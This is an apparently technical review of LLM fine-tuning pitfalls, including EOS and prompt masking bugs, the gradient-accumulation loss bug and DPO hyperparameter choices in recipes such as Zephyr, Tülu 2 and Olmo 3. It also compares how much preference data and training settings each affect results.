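Padding with the EOS token, which Huang and colleagues warn against, is harmless if the code identifies padding by its position. If the code instead masks every token with the padding ID, it also removes the real EOS token, at position 14 in the example, from the loss. The model then learns to write "Hello!" but isn't trained to stop there, so it may continue until it reaches the length limit.

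Users have reported for years that fine-tuned models fail to generate the end token. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, one user traced endless output to a data-preparation function in Transformers that always masks the padding token. Clay-Atlas' *mistral sft trainer cannot generate eos token* (2024) reports that a Mistral model fine-tuned with TRL never produced the end token in any test. The suggested remedies were to check the dataset for missing end tokens and to use a different padding token.

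These remedies address separate causes. In the TRL bug report *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn found that preprocessing sometimes failed to append the EOS token, which changing the padding token would not fix. Printing the end of one training sequence with its mask shows whether the EOS token is missing or has a mask value of 0.

Truncating long examples can also remove the EOS token. If the trainer then replaces the last remaining token with EOS, the model learns to stop in the middle of a sentence, which is arguably worse than not training it to stop on those examples.

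The opposite error is to include all the padding in the loss. *BackPlay* (2026) describes this error in LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's original training procedure hides and predicts padding EOS tokens like any others. When most examples are much shorter than the maximum length, the model trains on so many padding tokens that it predicts EOS too readily and ends its answers early. *BackPlay* includes only the first 16 EOS tokens after each response in the loss and reports that this solves the problem.

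### Formatting tokens in Llama 3's DPO loss

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta deliberately excluded header and termination tokens from the DPO loss, in both the chosen and the rejected response, to stabilize training. With these tokens in the loss, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that this happens because the loss tries to raise and lower the probability of tokens that occur in both responses at the same time.

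Masking the first assistant header has no effect in ordinary DPO, because the header follows the same prompt in the chosen and rejected sequences and its log-ratio cancels. Headers matter only later in a response, for instance when the model sends one message to a tool and another to the user, because the text before them then differs between the two sequences.

The end tokens of the chosen and rejected responses don't cancel in the DPO loss, because they follow different text. The loss raises the probability of stopping after the chosen response and lowers it after the rejected one. If the increase spreads to other text, the model might end abruptly, and if the decrease spreads, it might repeat itself, so the hypothesis fits both symptoms. It also fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that DPO lowered the probability of EOS more than that of any other common token in a Mistral model.

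The same mask that stops a model from learning to end its answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may thus be useful in DPO, where the model has already learned to end them. Meta also added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.2, partly to preserve formatting. This combination worked for Meta, but the paper doesn't measure the effect of the mask with or without the SFT loss, so a team that copies only the mask can't rely on Meta's result.

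### Prompt tokens in the loss

If the trainer counts the prompt, positions 2 to 14 of the example have a mask value of 1, and ten of these 13 tokens lie outside the response. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to write the user's messages and the headers as well as its own answers. One forum post, *Zephyr tags in repsonse, after fin etuning*, describes replies that began with a role marker and sometimes continued with an invented user message. Training on the whole conversation could produce this, though the thread doesn't establish the cause.

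Including the prompt in the loss isn't always a mistake. A forum answer in *MedGemma finetuning* describes training on both prompt and answer as a standard approach and the default in TRL's SFT trainer. In the SmolLM3 experiments, masking the user's messages improved benchmark scores by only a few points. The largest gain was on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Hugging Face suspects this is because the model became less likely to restate the prompt.

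A team that wants to mask the prompt has to check that it is masked. *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels* explains that storing data as conversations makes TRL apply the template but doesn't by itself mask the user's part. TRL can train only on the assistant's messages, but *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* notes that this option works only if the template marks where those messages begin and end. TRL therefore includes patched templates for several model families. The Gemma one leaves the assistant header outside the marked part, because the software, not the model, writes this header.

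The playbook handles this differently in an example that prints a short conversation's token IDs and their mask. The mask includes 28 tokens, of which 22 are the answer's text and one is the end marker. The other five are three header tokens, line breaks after the end marker, and a stray token before the header that appears to come from the template code's indentation. Including them probably does little harm because the model quickly learns such predictable tokens, but the example shows how easily template formatting can end up in the training data.

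In ordinary DPO, including the prompt tokens in the loss calculation has no effect, because both responses follow the same prompt and its log-ratio cancels. This holds as long as the trainer doesn't truncate the prompt differently in the two sequences. Including them can change the loss in length-normalized DPO. TRL's version divides by the number of unmasked tokens, so leaving the prompt unmasked increases the divisor.

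Suppose a 100-token prompt has a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one. With a normalized beta of 5, dividing by response length gives effective ordinary betas of 0.0125 for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one. If the length mistakenly includes the prompt, the divisors become 500 and 200, and the effective betas fall to 0.01 and 0.025. This reduces the chosen response's weight by a fifth and the rejected response's by half.

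### The gradient-accumulation error

The best-documented bug in this group is a wrong divisor in the loss. When a batch doesn't fit into memory, the trainer splits it into mini-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

The SFT loss is an average over counted tokens. With $S_j$ for the summed loss of mini-batch $j$, $m_j$ for its number of counted tokens and $G$ for the number of mini-batches, the correct loss and the one that many libraries computed are

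$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_j S_j}{\sum_j m_j} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j \frac{S_j}{m_j}$$

The two agree if every mini-batch has the same number of counted tokens. If one has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 with an average loss of 1.0, the correct loss is 1.1, but the old formula gives 1.5. More importantly, each token in the small mini-batch counts nine times as much as one in the large mini-batch.

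In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024) described the error on 15 October 2024 and released a fix for Unsloth. They credit someone named Zhaofeng with discovering it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it the week before their post. A day after the post, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that the error affected the trainer in Transformers and described a correction. The maintainers therefore clearly confirmed this error, unlike the one in the Alignment Handbook report.

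Users noticed the bug because the training loss was higher when they used more accumulation steps. Daniel and Michael's proof that this always happens with two mini-batches assumes that every example has the same total loss regardless of its length. If the averages in the example above are swapped, the old formula gives 1.5, which is lower than the correct loss of 1.9. The reliable sign of the bug is therefore that the loss changes, in either direction, with the number of accumulation steps.

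Daniel and Michael also compared the weights of LoRA models trained with and without accumulation. The distance between them rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of steps increased, compared with 0.0068 from rounding errors alone. They report no benchmark scores, so we can't tell whether the difference mattered to users.

muellerzr (2024), in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, reproduced the error on a 135-million-parameter model. After the correction, the losses with and without accumulation agreed to about five decimal places. The post adds that training on several GPUs causes the same problem, because each GPU knows only its own number of tokens. An exact result requires the GPUs to exchange these numbers, though the results were very close without this step.

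Ordinary DPO averages over pairs, so it avoids the bug when every mini-batch has the same number of pairs. The bug can still affect the SFT model that DPO starts from, and any SFT loss added to the DPO loss. It can also affect PPO and its variants if they average over tokens. With one response per mini-batch, the old formula averages within each response and then across responses, even if the code was meant to weight all tokens equally. This weighting lets wrong answers grow longer with little added penalty.

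Related errors have appeared since. In an Unsloth pull request, mmathew23 reports that a setting in Transformers 4.57 caused the loss of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models to be scaled down twice. With 16 accumulation steps, the gradients would be 16 times too small. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor like this, so the distorted loss values may have mattered more. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, a custom loss function must use the total token count that the trainer provides. Otherwise the trainer still divides by the number of accumulation steps, and the original error can return.

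### Why the loss hides these faults

A falling loss shows that the model is getting better at predicting the counted tokens in the sequences it receives, but not that the right tokens are being counted. A bad mask can even lower the reported loss. If the 23 useful tokens in the playbook's example had an average loss of 1.0 and the other five had almost none, counting all 28 would give a reported loss of 0.82.

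muellerzr's post about gradient accumulation contains an accidental example. A language model should learn to predict the next token, so the code has to shift the labels by one position. As printed, the post's code shifts them once while preparing the data and again in the loss function, which trains the model to predict the token after the next one. The loss curve still looked fairly smooth. The error is the same with and without accumulation, so the comparison remains useful, but neither curve reveals it.

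Held-out loss is unlikely to reveal these bugs because the validation data usually go through the same code as the training data. In *Sudden Loss Drop and Poor Performance During Model Training*, a user reports that training and evaluation loss both dropped sharply during the first epoch, but the model performed poorly when tested. Nobody in the thread identifies the cause.

Benchmarks can miss these faults too. The popular evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness makes the chat template optional, and turning it on also removes the space that normally precedes the answer (*Chat Templates*). A model trained without a template may score well with the option off and fail only when people chat with it. Tests that compare the probabilities of given answers don't require the model to stop generating, so they don't detect a missing EOS token either.

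Faults that visibly change the loss are easier to find. The SmolLM3 developers noticed at once that their loss looked very different after they changed how they distributed training over GPUs. A bug was storing weights and gradients with too little precision. They saw no such sign of the missing system prompts, and they now recommend talking to a model even when its benchmark scores look fine. This works best with the template and software that users will have.

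### Frequency and cost

Bug reports can't show how common these faults are, because they come only from people who noticed a problem and decided to report it. A public table of TRL discussions, *trl metrics*, contains roughly 11,800 comments from April 2020 to July 2025. Counting the comments about templates or masks would measure how often users discuss these faults, but the number of unaffected training runs would still be unknown.

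It is also uncertain how much a bug harmed the model without a rerun. Teams usually fix a bug and move on, often changing other things at the same time. SmolLM3's missing system prompts provide the clearest before-and-after comparison here, and the benchmarks showed no effect even though the model had not been following its instructions. A useful rerun would keep the data, settings and random seeds the same, change only the faulty step, and evaluate complete responses generated with the template users will have.

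## What the published open recipes set, and what they leave unsaid

Unlike a bug report, a published recipe describes a combination of settings that worked at least once, but it usually omits the failed attempts that came before. The table compares the DPO settings of Zephyr, from Hugging Face, with those of the Tülu and Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI. Unmarked values come from the release's own paper. Values marked with an asterisk come from elsewhere and are unconfirmed. A dash means the table gives no value, though the developers may well have published one.

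| Recipe | DPO variant | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Preference pairs | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Ordinary | 0.1 (code: 0.01*) | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | About 64,000 | SFT model |
| Tülu 2, 7B to 70B | Ordinary | As Zephyr | 5e-7 | 3 | As Zephyr | Filtered UltraFeedback | – |
| Tülu 3 | Length-normalized* | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Length-normalized* | 5* | 8e-8* | – | – | – | – |
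| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Length-normalized* | 5* | 7e-8* | – | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Length-normalized* | 5* | 1e-6* | – | – | 258,622* | – |

### From the DPO paper to Zephyr

The DPO paper appeared in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people needed until about the autumn to work out the right data and settings, and that Zephyr and Tülu 2 then prompted a wave of open research. He co-wrote the papers on both models, so this is a participant's account.

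In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 200,000 filtered UltraChat dialogues and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts has four responses scored by GPT-4. The team paired the best response with a random one of the other three, rather than always the worst, because they wanted varied pairs whose responses were harder to tell apart.

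Zephyr uses a beta of 0.1, the same as in the DPO paper's appendix, and a learning rate of 5e-7, half the appendix's value. Zephyr added a data recipe, code that others could run, and a 7-billion-parameter model that beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench.

In the paper's ablations, the SFT model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and one epoch of DPO raised this to 7.00. The released model, trained with three epochs of DPO, scored 7.34. When DPO was applied to the base model without SFT, the model scored only 4.76 and failed to learn the chat template. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked the preferred response higher in almost every training pair. This normally signals overfitting, but chat scores kept improving with further training. However, when SFT had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. A team that copies the three DPO epochs therefore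 also needs to know how long the SFT stage was.

The paper reports no runs with another beta or learning rate and doesn't explain how the team chose these values. A lack of compute probably didn't prevent more runs, because a typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. Nine runs would have taken at most 576 GPU-hours.

### Zephyr's conflicting betas

The Zephyr paper refers readers to Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook for the full settings, but the handbook's value for beta seems to differ from the paper's. In *Question*, eengad asked whether a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the Zephyr recipe had used a beta of 0.1, which eengad took to be the handbook's default. The reply gave the value as 0.01, as in the "original recipe", and linked to line 16 of Zephyr's configuration file. It also suggested that a newer recipe used 0.05.

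A workshop by Tunstall and Beeching also used a beta of 0.01, with a learning rate of 5e-6, according to *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, a forum post by someone who couldn't get the workshop's code to run. But these settings are for a version of Zephyr trained with QLoRA. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model with compressed weights.

Later papers mostly repeat the paper's value. Liu and colleagues, for example, say Zephyr was trained with a beta of 0.1. I would trust this value for the released model, because the team reported it themselves, whereas a configuration file can change after a release. Someone who runs the handbook's code may still get a model trained with a beta of 0.01, a tenth of the published value.

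Published training metrics can settle such a dispute. TRL logs each response's implicit reward, beta times the log-ratio. The model card *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* lists an average reward of −0.861 for the chosen responses in the evaluation data, and an average log-probability of −336.2. Subtracting the log-ratio from the log-probability gives the reference model's own log-probability:

| Assumed beta | Log-ratio of the chosen response | Implied log-probability under the reference model |
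|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −86.1 | −250.2 |
| 0.1 | −8.6 | −327.6 |

Anyone can run the public SFT model on the same responses, with the same template and truncation, and see which number it produces. The same check works for the full Zephyr model if its metrics are available, and it needs no information from the developers.

### How Tülu 2 took over Zephyr's settings

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Zephyr's setup for Tülu 2, which they built on the 7, 13 and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They call the low learning rate of 5e-7 "required for stable and effective DPO training", but the main text shows no runs at other rates. They were surprised that settings from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave stable training at all three sizes.

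The table shows scores before and after DPO. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. The last column is the average of seven benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and TydiQA but not MT-Bench.

| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | TydiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
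| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

The settings carried over in that training remained stable and AlpacaEval scores rose by 8.5 to 11.2 points. But the drop in TydiQA scores grew with model size, and at 70 billion parameters it pulled the average below that of the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that was mostly English. A lower learning rate or fewer epochs might also have reduced it, but only one setting was tried at each size, so this remains unknown. In the grid search by Mahadik and colleagues, good settings for small models were often bad for large ones.

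On AlpacaEval, Zephyr's answers were almost twice as long as those of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, although both teams used UltraFeedback and the same learning rate. The base models and the SFT data differed, and either could explain the difference in length.

Copying settings made sense for the largest model because its three epochs took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system. Trying nine settings would have occupied that system for about two months.

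### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The next Tülu release, Tülu 3, changed the loss to length-normalized DPO with a reference model, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of TRL settings for published methods. The page traces this loss to an ablation in the SimPO paper.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they tuned settings on their own models, running each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other changes. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine of the project's 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs.

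The Olmo 3 values in the table are unconfirmed and need checking against the paper's appendix before use. If they are right, the learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter Think model was 12.5 times lower than for the Instruct model, which is the same size but answers directly, and both models used a normalized beta of 5. That is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.01 for a 500-token answer and 0.001 for a 5,000-token reasoning trace.

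Olmo 3's developers also reportedly found that DPO training past a certain point hurts performance, and that this point depends on the task, but this too is unconfirmed. Zephyr did better after three epochs than after one, but its team judged the number of epochs by chat benchmarks, so the two findings may not conflict. A model could keep improving in chat while its mathematics got worse, as happened in the PPO runs that Ivison and colleagues extended to three epochs.

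The Olmo 3 Instruct values have some outside support. Using Olmo 3's public preference data, Mahadik and colleagues found that a learning rate of 1e-6 and an ordinary beta of 0.01 worked best overall for Qwen3-8B. These match the Instruct values when answers are about 500 tokens long. The match is better evidence than if they had reused Olmo 3's numbers, because they ran a separate search on another model family.

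The Olmo 3 release includes the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, so outsiders can look up a setting that the paper doesn't mention.

### What library defaults carry

Many teams leave most settings at the training library's defaults. According to Hugging Face, TRL's DPO trainer defaults to a learning rate of 1e-6, while the general trainer it builds on defaults to 5e-5. A newcomer who changes nothing therefore starts with the low learning rate that people had to discover in 2023. The DPO trainer also turns dropout off and uses the starting model as the reference model if the user doesn't specify one. For LoRA and similar adapters, the documentation suggests a learning rate of about 1e-5.

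Some defaults suit only certain data. TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and response combined. Longer examples lose the end of the response, including its EOS token, and most long reasoning traces would lose their final answer.

The number format of the weights is also easy to miss. TRL loads a model in 32-bit format if the user passes its name. If the user loads the model with the Transformers library before passing it to TRL, the model's configuration sets the format, which is BF16 for many recent models. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step. Neighbouring BF16 numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so at a learning rate of 1e-6, rounding erases the change to a weight of that size. Only weights smaller than about 0.0005 would change, unless the training software keeps a more precise copy. The number format matters even more in a recipe with a learning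 rate of 8e-8.

Defaults also differ between libraries. EasyDeL, another training library, has the same default learning rate as TRL but different settings for updating a reference model that follows the model in training. EasyDeL mixes in 90% of the current weights every 64 steps, while TRL mixes in 60% every 512 steps. TRL's values come from the TR-DPO paper by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which uses 60% for the soft update and 512 steps for the hard one. As documented, TRL's defaults combine the two into an update that the paper's main comparisons did not test.

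### Settings that TRL attributes to papers

Comments beside the code in the *Paper Index* show where practitioners had to look for many values. The beta for AOT, a DPO variant, comes from a figure caption. The learning rate for CPO comes from the official code, and the KL coefficient for GSPO, a GRPO variant, comes from a comment on GitHub.

Hugging Face notes in its index that the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced GRPO, "doesn't specify its hyperparameters", and substitutes values from the DeepSeek-R1 paper. It says its DeepSeek-R1 example in turn follows Open-R1, another project's recipe. Users who copy the DeepSeekMath example therefore train with another model's settings under the name of the original method. The note about missing hyperparameters is Hugging Face's reading, so the paper is still worth checking for the original values.

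Ten of the index's 20 entries for DPO and its variants give both a beta and a learning rate:

| Learning rate | Methods, with beta in brackets |
|---|---|
| 2e-7 | APO (0.1) |
| 5e-7 | BCO (0.01), SPPO (0.001), RPO (0.01), DiscoPOP (0.05) |
| 1e-6 | DPO (0.1), EXO (0.1), TR-DPO (0.05) |
| 5e-6 | NCA (0.01) |
| 1e-3 | Robust DPO (0.1) |

Seven of the ten learning rates are 5e-7 or 1e-6, while the betas range from 0.001 to 0.1. Some of the spread in beta arises because the variants use it in different formulas. The two learning rates are evidently safe starting points, but the list can't show that they are the best, because it contains only the settings each team kept.

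Some entries are risky to copy unchanged. The Tülu 3 entry sets only the length-normalized loss, so beta stays at TRL's default of 0.1, a fiftieth of the value given for Olmo 3. The DPO paper's entry applies the paper's batch size of 64 to each GPU, so the total batch size on eight GPUs is 512. It also omits the paper's 150 warm-up steps, and TRL uses none by default.

### How much agreement between recipes is worth

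Zephyr and Tülu 2 use the same learning rate because the Tülu team adopted Zephyr's, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for 5e-7. The projects also share people. Lambert co-wrote the Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Olmo 3 papers, and Kashif Rasul, who contributed TRL's DPO trainer, co-wrote the Zephyr paper. Both the Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams thank Eric Mitchell and Rafael Rafailov, two of DPO's inventors, for discussing the method with them, so some of the know-how passed through unpublished conversations.

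The amount of training also depends on the number of steps, so learning rates alone are a poor way to compare recipes. Zephyr's 64,000 pairs and batch size of 32 give 2,000 steps per epoch, or 6,000 over three epochs. Multiplying those steps by the learning rate of 5e-7 gives 0.0030, a rough ceiling on how far AdamW can move a weight. In the grid search by Mahadik and colleagues, the best UltraFeedback setting for Qwen3-8B had a learning rate eight times Zephyr's, but its product was 0.0019, about two-thirds of Zephyr's.

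TRL's defaults set three epochs, a learning rate of 1e-6 and eight pairs per GPU, so the number of training steps depends on the number of GPUs. On Zephyr's data, eight GPUs would take 3,000 steps, and the learning rate times the number of steps would be 0.0030, the same as Zephyr's. A single GPU would take 24,000 steps, making that product eight times as large. A paper that reports using the default settings therefore also needs to report the number of GPUs.

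## Studies that compare the effect of data with the effect of settings

Published recipes differ in both their training data and their settings, so readers can't tell from a good model which of the two made it good. Researchers have mostly varied one at a time, either training on many datasets with the same settings or trying many settings on the same dataset.

### Fourteen datasets with one DPO setting

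In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they labeled it in two ways. They used a learning rate of 5e-7, a beta of 0.01 and three epochs. They attribute these values to the Zephyr recipe, although the Zephyr paper lists a beta of 0.1.

The table shows some of the results. The average covers factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and the last column leaves out safety.

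| Training data | Pairs | Average | Safety | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.8 | 91.8 | 49.8 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of aspect scores | 60,908 | 61.0 | 91.9 | 54.8 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 60.3 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 93.1 | 52.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 93.1 | 51.1 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 56.9 | 90.4 | 50.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.2 | 90.7 | 49.4 |
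| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 50.2 |

The 14 averages ran from 51.5 to 61.0, but much of this spread comes from safety. Without that category, they span 5.4 points instead of 9.5. Chatbot Arena's volunteers apparently preferred more toxic answers, and the model trained on their votes lost 34 points in safety, though it did slightly better than the SFT model in the other five categories.

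That is still more than noise would explain. The paper reports scores of 62.2 and 61.7 for the same PPO setup in different places, which suggests that repeated runs differ by about half a point. If scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, 14 equally good datasets would span about 1.7 points.

The two versions of UltraFeedback use the same prompts and candidate responses. One selects the chosen response by GPT-4's overall score, and the other by the mean of GPT-4's scores for separate aspects. The second version did 0.7 points better, but with one result for each version, the difference could be due to chance.

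*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five datasets on newer models, again with fixed training settings. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

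The same three datasets gave the best results on both models, which supports the view that some data is simply better. The effect of the code dataset, however, depended partly on the model. It raised the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval by about 12 points on both models, but on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the Llama model fell from 55.0 to 45.1, while the Qwen model didn't get worse. A gentler setting might have prevented the Llama model's drop, but the comparison can't show this.

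Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches are surely errors in the reward model's scores. Still, the team used these scores, along with ratings of prompt quality, to select a mixture from all five datasets. The mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on key benchmarks.

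### Which response in a pair matters more

The best evidence on individual pairs comes from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). Pan, Cai and colleagues started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time and averaged three runs with different seeds. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

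| Quality of the varied response | Chosen varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected varies, chosen is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |

Pairing the best response with the worst gave 36.5%, compared with 12.7% for the SFT model. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response changed the result by at most 2.9 points.

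Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected response, so the wider gap could explain the gain. To test this, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses and changed only the rejected ones. In one dataset, narrowing the average gap from 3.5 to 1.9 reward-model points lowered the win rate by 1.4 percentage points. In another, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8 percentage points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points.

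*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes conflicting advice in the literature, where some methods maximize the gap and others look for pairs with minimal differences. If the results by Pan and colleagues hold more widely, the choice between these approaches has a fairly small effect.

Much of the benefit from good chosen responses doesn't require DPO. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the best responses reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while a version of DPO that used the same chosen responses and sampled the rejected ones from the model in training reached 37.6%. Pan and colleagues show why the two results are so close. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so when beta is small, the rejected responses contribute almost nothing and the DPO gradient is close to the SFT gradient multiplied by half of beta. AdamW largely cancels such a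 factor, so beta should matter little in this special case.

An earlier experiment by Ivison and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that chosen responses are important. They built three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs from the responses of strong, middling and weak models. The models trained on these sets averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively, so stronger sources brought no benefit. They concluded that the preference labels matter more than the quality of the responses.

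But all three results are close to the SFT model's 56.8. These runs used a sixth of the data for the same number of epochs, so they had about a sixth of the steps, which may have been too few for a difference to appear. The benchmarks also differ. In the newer study, changing the chosen responses from low to best quality raised AlpacaEval 2 by 10.7 points but GSM8K by only 1.1, so an average over many skills would show a smaller effect.

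Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by prompt source and found that the source matters. The averages ranged from 56.7 for the smallest subset (811 pairs) to 58.9 for the largest (about 21,000 pairs), so the number of pairs, and therefore of training steps, could explain much of the difference.

### How fixed settings can favour one dataset

The argument that know-how matters starts with experiments that keep the data fixed and vary the settings. On a single dataset, the best and worst DPO settings that Mahadik and colleagues tried were 295 Elo points apart, more than DPO's whole gain over the SFT model. A dataset that does badly in a comparison may therefore only have needed different settings.

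Theory also suggests that the two effects are hard to separate. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt, Pan and colleagues show that the DPO loss is lowest for

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

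The data determines the ratio, which is then raised to a power set by beta. Suppose a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones in one dataset, and 1.5 times as common in another. With beta at 0.5, the first dataset multiplies the response's weight by 4 and the second by 2.25. With beta at 0.1, the factors are 1,024 and 58. The same difference between datasets therefore has a much larger effect at the lower beta. Real training stops long before it reaches this solution, but there is no reason to expect the data to have the same effect at every beta.

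An invented example shows what this does to a comparison:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 60 | 55 |
| Dataset B | 56 | 60 |

A team that uses only setting 1 finds dataset A better by 4 points, while a team that uses only setting 2 finds dataset B better by 5. A team that tunes the settings for each dataset finds the two equally good. A study of settings has the same problem, because a team that has only dataset A will conclude that setting 1 is better in general.

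In their comparison of 14 datasets, Ivison and colleagues used settings they had chosen in pilot experiments on two of them, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback came first overall, and HH-RLHF came first among the human-labeled datasets. Both may simply be good data, but they were also the only datasets for which the team had checked the settings.

Even with the number of epochs fixed, a larger dataset gets more training. SHP-2 has 72 times as many pairs as PRM800k, the smallest dataset in the comparison, so at the same batch size its run has 72 times as many steps. When Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908, the trained model's average score dropped from 57.8 to 56.7, just below the SFT model's. The drop could be due to the smaller sample's reduced variety, the much shorter training, or both.

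In PPO, new preference data can also change the effective strength of the KL penalty, because it can change the spread of the reward model's scores. Ivison and colleagues trained a second 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of six datasets. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks given responses correctly, compared with 61.0 for the one trained on UltraFeedback alone. But the PPO model trained with the new reward model had a slightly lower average score, 61.6 instead of 62.2. The KL coefficient may have suited only the original reward model, although the team found PPO robust to differences in score range. RewardBench scores may also poorly predict how well a reward model works in training.

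The paper's most dramatic case involves the PPO prompts. Replacing the UltraFeedback prompts with a mixture that had more mathematics and code lowered the Llama 2 model's average from 62.8 to 62.4. On Llama 3, with the same settings, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The Llama 3 run probably failed in a way that other settings or another seed might have prevented, since it seems unlikely that the same prompts would be harmless for one model and very harmful for another.

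### Benchmark points and Elo

A spread of 295 Elo points can't be compared directly with one of 9.5 benchmark points. One way to compare them is to divide each spread by the best model's gain over the SFT model on the same measure.

| Study | What varied | Spread | Best gain over SFT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 14 datasets | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 2.3 |
| Ivison and colleagues, without safety | 14 datasets | 5.4 points | 5.0 points | 1.1 |
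| Djuhera and colleagues, Llama | 5 datasets | 3.8 points | 3.9 points | 1.0 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, Qwen | 5 datasets | 2.5 points | 3.0 points | 0.8 |
| Pan and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Quality of chosen responses | 10.7 points | 23.8 points | 0.4 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 16 settings | 295 Elo | 176 Elo | 1.7 |

A ratio above 1 only means that the worst option left the model worse than the SFT model. Bad settings have this effect, and so does training on Chatbot Arena votes. The spread between settings can exceed DPO's whole gain, which is a good reason to tune them but doesn't show that settings matter more than data.

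The ratios also depend on which options the researchers included. Adding a learning rate of 1e-3 to the grid would probably make settings look more important, and adding a dataset with reversed labels would do the same for data. A fair comparison needs options that a sensible team might pick. The 14 public datasets come close to this. The equivalent for settings would be the values in published recipes, but none of these studies has compared those values on the same model and data.

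### DPO against PPO

Ivison and colleagues trained the same SFT model with PPO and with DPO on five datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs. PPO had the higher average score on all five. Its lead ranged from 0.1 points on HH-RLHF to 1.2 points on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena 2023, with a mean of 0.7 points. PPO did better in reasoning, coding and safety, and worse in truthfulness. Without the safety category, the mean lead shrinks to about 0.35 points.

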